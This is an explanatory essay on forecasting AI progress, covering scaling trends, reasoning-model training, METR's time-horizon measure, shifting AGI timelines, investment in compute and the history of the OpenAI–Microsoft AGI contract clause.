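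Schaeffer and his colleagues were right that harsh scoring rules produced most of the jumps, but such rules are often appropriate. An accountant has no use for a total with four correct digits out of five. To predict when a model will become useful for a task, a forecaster would have to measure the smoothly improving quantity behind the score, and nobody knows what that quantity is for a task such as drafting a contract. Their reply also gives little support to the idea that all abilities improve together, because two abilities can both improve smoothly while one needs a thousand times as much compute as the other to start improving.

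### Tasks that got worse with size

Larger models did worse on some tests. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans (2021) wrote TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception or superstition. The best model they tried answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Within most model families, the largest models were the least truthful because they had learned their training text better, including its mistakes.

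Ian McKenzie and colleagues then ran a public contest to find more such tasks and published 11 in 2023. In one, the instructions redefine π as 462 and ask for its first digit. The right answer is 4, but larger models were more likely to answer 3, because they had learned the usual value of π more firmly.

Most of these results did not last. When Wei and colleagues tested larger models, with up to 540 billion parameters, on the 11 tasks, performance still fell steadily on only four. On six, it fell at first and then recovered. Fine-tuning probably helped with TruthfulQA. In the data that Burnell and colleagues analysed, TruthfulQA scores correlated closely with scores on reasoning tasks, where the large models that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions did best.

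More pre-training does not improve every ability at every step, but lasting declines seem to be rare. Tasks that barely improve with scale are a bigger problem for forecasters. Burnell and colleagues note that on BIG-bench, model size was closely related to performance on some tasks and unrelated to performance on others.

### Predicting test scores from loss

If pre-training improved every ability uniformly, a developer could predict a future model's score on any test from its loss. Researchers have tried this often enough to judge how accurate such predictions are.

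Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho (2025) re-examined published data on how test scores change as loss falls. Scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. In the rest, they stayed flat, jumped, fell or fluctuated. Small changes in the set-up, such as measuring loss on different text, could make a predictable trend unpredictable or even reverse a comparison between two sets of training data.

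Later the same year, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple were more optimistic. They predicted scores directly from training compute instead of from loss. When they kept the ratio of text to parameters fixed, a simple formula described accuracy well on several popular benchmarks, for models of up to 17 billion parameters.

These findings are compatible. A company that keeps its training method the same and tracks benchmarks whose scores change smoothly with scale can often predict its next model's scores. An outsider who tries to predict performance on an arbitrary task from only a general trend in loss or compute will probably fail more often than not.

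A model's scores on other tests seem to predict its score on a given test better than its loss does. Ruan and colleagues used scores on simple benchmarks to estimate how well models would act as agents, carrying out tasks over several steps. They accurately predicted GPT-4's performance using data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5, and programming ability mattered most. This supports the idea that abilities rise together. But the two agent benchmarks measured fairly short tasks in artificial settings, so the method may not predict how well models do real work that takes months.

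### Jaggedness in current models

Researchers use *jaggedness* to mean an uneven profile of ability, in which a system matches experts at some tasks but fails at others that people find easy. The term became popular after a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On a set of tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it finished about 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster than those without it. Another task looked about equally hard to the consultants, but the researchers had chosen it because it was beyond the model. On that task, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

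Models have improved enormously since then, but their abilities are still uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes leading systems that reach gold-medal standard on mathematics olympiad questions but fail at some apparently simple tasks. GPT-6 Astra also does very well on hard mathematics but fails many office tasks. Sutskever gave Patel an example from programming. A user asks a model to fix a bug, and it apologises and introduces a second one. When the user points that out, it apologises again and brings back the first. He could not reconcile this with the models' excellent results on hard tests. This is an anecdote from late 2025, and newer models may make this mistake less often.

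Benchmark percentages are a poor way to measure how uneven a model's abilities are, because the tests differ in difficulty. In July 2025, METR instead compared fields by the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In competition mathematics, programming and science questions, the best models could handle tasks that take people roughly one to three hours. For operating a computer by looking at the screen, the length was 40 to 100 times shorter. It was growing at a similar rate, though, which METR put at one doubling every two to six months in the stronger fields. At one doubling every four months, computer use would take about two years to reach the level the other fields had already reached.

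GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4 for lasting memory on the test by Hendrycks and his co-authors, and more pre-training alone can't provide that kind of memory.

Sutskever was talking about pre-training, and developers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning, so the uneven abilities of current models don't clearly count against his premise. The results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and the 77 models that Ruan and colleagues studied are more relevant. They support a weaker version of his premise, that scores on most tests rise together when developers add compute and text, but from very different levels and at different rates. He was describing an impression that pre-training made on people, and a chart of 42 benchmarks improving together could easily have given them that impression.

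The strong correlation also applies only to the kinds of ability that researchers have tested. Burnell and colleagues point out that their 27 tasks measured only three abilities, although the benchmark they came from was meant to cover a wide variety. None of the tests in the three factor studies required a model to spend months learning an unfamiliar job, so a high score on the common factor is little evidence that a model could do so.

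## The turn from pre-training to reinforcement learning, and how timelines moved

In December 2024, Sutskever said at NeurIPS, an AI research conference, that pre-training as researchers knew it would "unquestionably end" because there is only one internet to train on. Developers were already turning to reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can grade. Because developers choose which tasks to train on, forecasters had less reason to assume that all abilities would improve together.

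A year later Sutskever told Patel that the field had been in an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, when people tried ideas on modest computers. AlexNet needed only two graphics chips, and the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 in any experiment. An age of scaling followed from 2020 to 2025, when companies all enlarged the same recipe. He thought the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He had heard that companies were spending more compute on RL than on pre-training, but he was reluctant to call this scaling, because a model learns relatively little from each long attempt at a task.

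### GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025. Altman described it as giant and expensive and warned that it would not crush benchmarks. Many users found the improvement hard to notice, and OpenAI withdrew the model from its developer API within five months. But OpenAI's launch figures don't suggest that pre-training had stopped working. They compare GPT-4.5 with the older GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a much cheaper model trained heavily with RL.

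| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 9% | 37% | 87% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 54% | 71% | 80% |
| Exam questions in many languages | 82% | 85% | 81% |
| Fixing faults in existing software | 31% | 38% | 61% |
| Freelance programming jobs | 23% | 33% | 11% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, as one would expect from Sutskever's second premise. o3-mini scored 50 points higher than GPT-4.5 in mathematics and was also much better at fixing software bugs, but it scored 22 points lower on freelance programming.

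o3-mini is a *reasoning model*, which writes out long working before it answers. OpenAI introduced the first of its reasoning models, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training one in January 2025:

1. The model makes several attempts at a problem with a known answer. Suppose it makes eight.
2. A program gives each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two are right, the average mark is 0.25.
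3. The program subtracts the average from each mark, which leaves +0.75 for a right attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one. (DeepSeek also rescales these numbers.)
4. Training makes every step of the right attempts more probable and every step of the wrong ones less probable.

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every result is zero and the model learns nothing, so the problems have to be ones it solves only some of the time. DeepSeek applied this method to a pre-trained model without showing it any worked solutions, and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71%.

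The method uses a lot of compute for what it teaches, since even an attempt hundreds of pages long earns only one mark. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that this kind of RL might be only a millionth as efficient as pre-training, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and covers AI. The non-profit later added that Ord had little data, all from early reasoning models, and that developers had probably improved the method since. Sutskever expects them to improve it further with a value function, which estimates during an attempt whether it is going well, much as a chess player knows before the game ends that losing a piece was bad.

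80,000 Hours reports that more than two-thirds of the early reasoning models' improvement came from letting them think for longer. Developers pay for this extra thinking every time someone asks a question, so they can't keep multiplying it. But the price of a given result fell quickly. In late 2024 OpenAI spent about $4,500 a question to pass ARC-AGI-1, the first of the ARC puzzle benchmarks, and a year later it matched that performance for $11 a question.

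### Whether RL on mathematics improves anything else

Sutskever compared RL-trained models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, because she must have some ability that carries over to other work. The comparison depends on how well such training transfers, which researchers have tested in models.

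Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) assembled 92,000 checkable problems in six areas and compared RL on one area with RL on several. Models improved easily at mathematics, programming and science, even when the training problems came from other areas. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when trained on those tasks directly. The researchers suggested that pre-training text contains much more about the first three areas. On this account, RL mainly brings out what a model learned in pre-training, so it is limited by what the text left out.

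Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had gained little in other areas. They then trained versions of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. The versions trained with RL also improved in other areas, while those trained to imitate written solutions often lost general abilities. How broadly a model improves therefore depends on the training method as well as the choice of tasks.

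Researchers disagree about whether RL adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem. RL-trained models did better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved more problems. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL raises that 2% to 60%, the model seems to have gained a new ability, though it could already find the solution. Some AI researchers told 80,000 Hours that this argument misses the main benefit of RL. Older models almost never completed programming tasks of more than about ten minutes, however long they thought, while RL-trained models often complete tasks that take people hours.

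Experiments on small open models can also mislead. Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) rewarded one popular model at random during RL, and its mathematics score still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Many RL studies have used the first model's family, so some of their gains may reflect how that family was pre-trained.

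All these studies measured transfer between problems with definite answers. In early 2025, many people in the industry expected reasoning to generalise more widely, from mathematics to booking a flight or organising an event, just as instruction training had generalised to almost everything users asked for. According to 80,000 Hours, reasoning mostly did not generalise this way. Models got better at working by themselves around the end of the year, but 80,000 Hours attributes this to training on such tasks.

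### Patel's argument from the companies' behaviour

Patel thinks the tasks developers choose to train models on show that AGI is not close. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a supply chain of firms that build practice tasks for RL, such as navigating a website or building a financial model in Excel. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

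Patel illustrates the problem with a biologist who examines slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was easy to train for. Patel replies that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each small part of their jobs, or a new one for each laboratory that prepares its slides differently.

Some people say that companies need this training only to build an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for decades without success. He adds that an automated researcher doesn't need to make consultants' slides, so companies that train models to make slides must expect models to keep learning poorly.

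The companies' behaviour is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. A company that expected models to learn on the job in three years would still train them to use Excel now, because it wants customers in the meantime. It also makes sense to teach a common skill once, then copy it to every user. Patel accepts this for tools such as web browsers, but he says most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one workplace.

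A reader defending short timelines replied that AI doesn't have to discover a new way of learning unaided. If learning on the job is 5 to 15 years away at the current pace, AI that writes all the code and helps to analyse experiments might shorten that to 1 to 3 years. The reader also suggested that a company's AI systems could learn collectively. Even if they needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person, tens of thousands of copies could gather it in parallel. The reader conceded that this would not work for fighting a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to 1,000 different wars.

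Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that needing a new idea doesn't mean AGI is far away. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. If the last comparable discovery came *a* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is t ÷ (a + t). The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so the formula gives a 50% chance of an equally important discovery within nine years and a 25% chance within three. But the rule uses no information about AI, and the next important discovery may not be the one needed for learning on the job. Patel himself expects AGI within "the next decade or two", which would once have been an aggressive forecast.

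### METR's time horizon

Forecasters who had relied on pre-training trends needed a measure that covered RL-trained models too, and many chose METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do programming, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI models and fits a curve like this one to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

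- t is the time a person needs for the task.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon. A task of that length has a 50% chance of success.
- s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Together, these imply that s is about 0.41 and determine the rest of the curve.

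| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The curve is so flat near the middle that a gain of ten percentage points in success rate doubles the horizon. A model that is only somewhat more reliable can therefore appear to handle much longer tasks.

Ryan Greenblatt (2025) calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 in 2025. The choice of tasks affects these rates. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the new set lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in its own index and in mathematics scores.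 The best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast.

METR can estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% only if it has tasks that the model usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of them. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. At one doubling every 131 days, that range covers about 16 months of progress. In May METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

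METR warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of an employee's work. The people it timed were new to each task, so their times resemble those of a new hire or a contractor. The tasks also have clear goals that a program can check, and models do worse when the work is messier. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people is too small and too biased to support any broad conclusion.

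Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from inside the companies. After adjusting for unclear or impossible tasks, Naam finds that models succeed 80% of the time on researchers' real tasks that are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The extrapolated lengths are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured, because an expert in the field may work up to ten times as fast as METR's generally skilled programmers. Even a tenfold difference in speed would leave the extrapolations three or four times too long.

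### AI 2027 and its updates

The best-known forecast to use METR's measure is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Alexander and others published in April 2025. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and an intelligence explosion follows. Lifland said in the AXRP episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed, and that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. According to 80,000 Hours, by the time it came out they expected superhuman programming about a year and a half later than in the story.

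The forecast allowed for the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 15% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite within about 27 months (4 ÷ 0.15). With a constant doubling time of four months, it would grow only about 100-fold in the same period. The forecast depends heavily on which assumption is right, and a few years of noisy data aren't enough to tell.

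Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this one of the method's "huge weaknesses" and are unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough for an automated coder. They now give more weight to *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In their simplest model, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If present uplift were only 1.04, which he regards as roughly the lowest possible value, the date would be April 2030.

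Forecasts based on the time horizon, uplift and companies' revenue all gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be more confident. But the same people chose the inputs to all three, and the AI Futures Project concedes that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### Why timelines moved

Timelines shortened after GPT-3, when Cotra moved her median from 2052 to about 2040. They shortened again after ChatGPT and GPT-4, when the surveyed researchers moved their date for HLMI 13 years earlier. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 shortened them further around the start of 2025. Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Hassabis said it was probably three to five years away.

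During 2025 many forecasters moved their dates back. Gains in reasoning had not carried over to messy work, and RL and longer thinking looked too expensive to keep multiplying. Greenblatt had thought horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two. *AI 2027* had also left out of its model the tendency of research to get harder as people make the easier discoveries, and correcting this added one to two years to its forecast.

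| Forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First general AI system (Metaculus), during 2025 | July 2031 | November 2033 |
| Automated coder (Kokotajlo), early 2026 | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (Kokotajlo), August to November 2026 | End of 2028 | 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland), by November 2026 | About 2030 | 2027 |

The first change in timelines in 2026 followed the release of models much better at programming and long tasks. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes how Kokotajlo revised his timelines that spring. 80,000 Hours thought models might simply have become useful enough for ordinary workplaces, which could feel like an acceleration even if progress was steady.

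The larger change came in November, after four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. They reported that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, as measured by Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guessed that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

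The AI Futures Project's forecasters had not expected this. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Their separate methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

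METR was less sure of its own figures. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

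Others concerned about AI risk moved less far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks people who were surprised had ignored what the companies had been saying for months. One sceptic of the intelligence explosion told readers that METR's report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

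### How the forecasts scored

Many forecasts of AGI can't be checked yet, but some shorter-range ones can. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid experienced forecasters to predict results on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best model then scored 7%. The forecasters expected the top score to reach 13% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50% in June 2022, about three years earlier than they had predicted.

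| Result in June 2022 | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU, the 57-subject exam | 57% | 68% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73% | 75% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70% | 67% |

Two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% probability ranges. Minerva's success shows that a general trend was a poor guide, because forecasters had to predict what developers would choose to work on as well as how fast models would improve. Google had further trained a large language model on mathematical and scientific text, then had it answer each question many times and pick the most common answer. With a single answer, it would have scored 34%.

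The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest in 2022, with superforecasters and AI experts, and graded its short-range questions in 2025. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025.

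80,000 Hours describes a survey from the start of 2025 in which people who expected fast progress made more accurate forecasts. On average they were about right on the benchmarks, but they underestimated the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when it reached about $30 billion.

Forecasts of AI's wider effects have often expected change too soon. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but this did not happen across the industry. A self-assessment of *AI 2027* in August 2026 found that events were moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. *AI 2027* correctly predicted rapid automation of programming in early 2026 and was roughly right about how far Chinese models would lag behind. But it wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and its largest numerical error was about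 how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

In that assessment, the speed-up of AI research was much further behind schedule than their other measures. Three months later, after METR's report, they put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Anthropic's research may really have sped up that much, but such a sharp reversal also suggests that nobody can yet measure the speed-up well.

### The models of 2026 and Sutskever's view of scale

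AI progress did not pause in what Sutskever called the "age of research." In the year after he said he doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, companies' models improved greatly, and an unreleased OpenAI model produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

But nobody has increased scale a hundredfold since Sutskever spoke. At the growth rates in Crox's analysis, training compute rises about 3.6-fold a year, so a hundredfold increase would take until the middle of 2029. Counting better algorithms would bring that forward to late 2027, but better algorithms come from research, which Sutskever thought companies should do. For the same reason, his view is compatible with METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic.

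The gains came from many modest improvements at once. 80,000 Hours lists better pre-training data, more efficient RL, more sensible use of thinking time and better software around the models. No company has announced the kind of new learning principle Sutskever had in mind, so his critics can fairly say that developers got a long way without one. He can reply that, if Naam's figures are right, models still succeed reliably only on short pieces of real research work. He also never said what would count as transforming everything, so both sides can cite the same models as evidence.

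A fair test of scaling would use the 2025 training recipe with 100 times the compute and change nothing else. No company is likely to run it, because one that could afford that much compute would also want to use everything it had learned since 2025.

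## How the expectations directed money and research

A forecast about technology can influence how that technology develops, because its readers include the people who decide what to fund and build. If companies bought more chips because they expected larger models to be better, that expectation helped cause the progress that followed.

### How a promise becomes an obligation

Sociologists were studying this effect in other technologies long before ChatGPT. Harro van Lente described in his 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*, how promises turn into requirements. Mads Borup and colleagues brought such studies together in 2006 as the "sociology of expectations". As Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, summarises their work, promising a technology helps to create the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true. The process runs roughly like this:

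1. Researchers say that a technology will do something valuable.
2. Investors and engineers who believe them commit money and careers to it.
3. Other people see all this activity and take it as a sign that the promise is sound. Rivals join in because they are afraid of being left behind.
4. Those who accepted the money have to deliver, so the promise becomes a set of targets.

In the third step, people can easily count the same evidence twice. If a hundred companies enter a field because of one paper, that paper is still the only evidence. But the process works the same way for true and false promises, so finding it in an industry doesn't show that the industry's promises are false.

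### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year. He predicted that the number would rise from about 60 to about 65,000 by 1975, though he had only a few data points and no physical law required the trend to continue. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years.

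The chip industry later used Gordon Moore's forecast as a schedule. A new generation of chips needs new machines, chemicals and design software from many suppliers, all ready at the same time. From the 1990s, chip companies published shared roadmaps that listed the feature sizes required for each coming generation and the problems nobody could yet solve. Each company kept to the schedule largely because it expected the others to, since a supplier that finished early would have no customers and one that finished late would lose them to a competitor.

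Keeping up with Moore's law became steadily more expensive. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Companies sustained the trend by hiring more researchers, even though each one contributed much less.

Shared expectations did not help where technology reached physical limits. Around 2000, Intel expected its Pentium 4 design to reach a clock speed of about 10 gigahertz. The chips got too hot, and the fastest one Intel sold ran at 3.8 gigahertz.

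### From scaling laws to capital spending

Scaling laws let AI companies estimate a large model's loss before paying for it, based on how loss fell in smaller models. This made scaling the low-risk investment that Sutskever described to Patel. However, the estimate removes only a technical risk, and a company that can predict its next model's loss precisely may still not know what customers will pay for the model.

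Altman wrote in February 2025 that a model's intelligence equals the log of the resources put into it. If so, each equal gain in intelligence costs ten times as much as the last, and the spending is worthwhile only if the value of intelligence rises even faster. In the same post he said that it does, and that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. Better results from a larger model support his claim about resources, but only revenue can support his claim about value.

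Private investment in AI was 18 times as high in 2022 as in 2013, according to *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024), though ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. Capital spending then grew very quickly. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025 and, after their first-quarter results, planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans further. These totals include warehouses and other things besides AI, but data centres account for most of the growth.

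High expectations also let a company raise more money while giving up less ownership. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). That sum buys less than 1% of the company, but would have bought nearly 14% at the $80 billion valuation of an earlier funding round. A company whose investors expect AGI can therefore buy far more compute than one whose investors expect a useful office product, which gives it a better chance of building the more capable system.

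OpenAI's obligations have grown too. In October 2025, it agreed to buy a further $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*, a consumer-finance article that relies on other outlets' reporting, says that OpenAI expects about $36 billion of revenue in 2026 and that from 2026 to 2030 it will spend nearly $280 billion more than it takes in. OpenAI needs either much better products or investors who still expect them, because it can't meet such commitments by selling its current products at today's scale.

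OpenAI's suppliers depend on the same expectation. Microsoft, which has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, received $10 billion in revenue from it between July and September 2026, or almost 11% of Microsoft's total, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. Some of that revenue is money that investors gave OpenAI, so Microsoft's rising sales are not fully independent evidence of demand for AI.

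### Whether research narrowed

Sutskever told Patel that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room". He said everyone began doing the same thing until there were "more companies than ideas by quite a bit", but he offered no measurement of this.

The best direct evidence of narrowing predates the period he was describing. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), by Joel Klinger and colleagues, analysed AI papers on a large public archive and found that the diversity of topics had stopped growing in recent years. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range than academic ones and concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing power. Bernard Koch and colleagues found in 2021 that researchers working on the same task increasingly relied on the same few datasets. Both studies suggest that narrowing began before GPT-3, so the belief in scaling may have strengthened a trend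 that deep learning had already started.

Most later evidence concerns people and equipment. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in 2023 that companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. About 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. These figures fit Sutskever's account, but a researcher who moves from a university to Google may keep working on the same subject.

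Published papers are also an increasingly poor record of what companies study. Sutskever declined to tell Patel his own ideas about how people learn so well, because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". According to Patel, public estimates put OpenAI's spending on experiments at $5–6 billion a year, far more than any university could spend on untried ideas. Sutskever replied that the big companies divide their research among many products. The boom has also funded some dissent, since investors paid for Sutskever's own company to look for something different.

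Thais argues that funders who want quick returns push researchers into a "novelty trap", in which they exaggerate how fast and original their work is. This pressure would favour work that produces impressive results soon, though she doesn't measure how far topics have shifted. Researchers' opinions seem to have narrowed less than their funding. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Some of them probably work on language models anyway because that work offers jobs and access to computers.

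Concentrating on one method can be sensible if it works, but then nobody learns how well the others would have done. Sutskever said that in the 1990s people with good ideas often couldn't convince anyone, because their computers were too small for a persuasive demonstration. He thinks this is no longer a serious obstacle, since the largest of the original transformer experiments used 64 chips, equivalent to about two of today's.

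### AGI as a contract term

For almost seven years, a large sum of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once AGI existed. OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would escape the deal by announcing AGI too early.

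OpenAI's charter defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which was too loose to settle a dispute over whether AGI had been reached. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 that the systems must also be able to generate the maximum profits to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted that OpenAI did not then expect its first annual profit until 2029.

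The profit test protected investors, but it is a poor measure of intelligence. A chatbot that earned $100 billion from advertising would meet that part of the definition, while a system that could do every job might fail to meet it if competition kept its price close to its cost. But the test was easier to apply than the charter, because accountants can estimate profits.

The companies changed the terms twice more.

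| Period | What AGI would end | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2025 | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology | OpenAI |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's research methods | An independent panel of experts, after OpenAI declared AGI |
| Since April 2026 | Nothing in the published terms | Nobody |

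According to Microsoft's (2025) summary of the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if they reached AGI. It would lose access to OpenAI's research methods in 2030 at the latest. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI by itself, but it would face limits on compute if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI.

Microsoft's announcement of 27 April (Microsoft, 2026) doesn't mention AGI. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause has been dropped. The immediate reason for the new terms was that OpenAI wanted to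 sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might break their contract.

Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) concludes that the term "AGI" now has almost only narrative weight. Five months later, Greg Brockman said of GPT-6 Astra that "we're there," with no known effect on what OpenAI and Microsoft owed each other. Under the previous terms, a formal declaration would have required the expert panel to decide whether AGI had been reached, which Brockman and his critics still dispute.

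### The critics' account

Several critics think the vagueness of AGI helps the companies that promise it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes ordinary hype, which rises quickly and often ends in disappointment, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time. Nobody can check such a promise now, so investment can continue for much longer. Backers of a vague product can redefine it after a failure, whereas a narrowly defined product such as insulin either works or doesn't.

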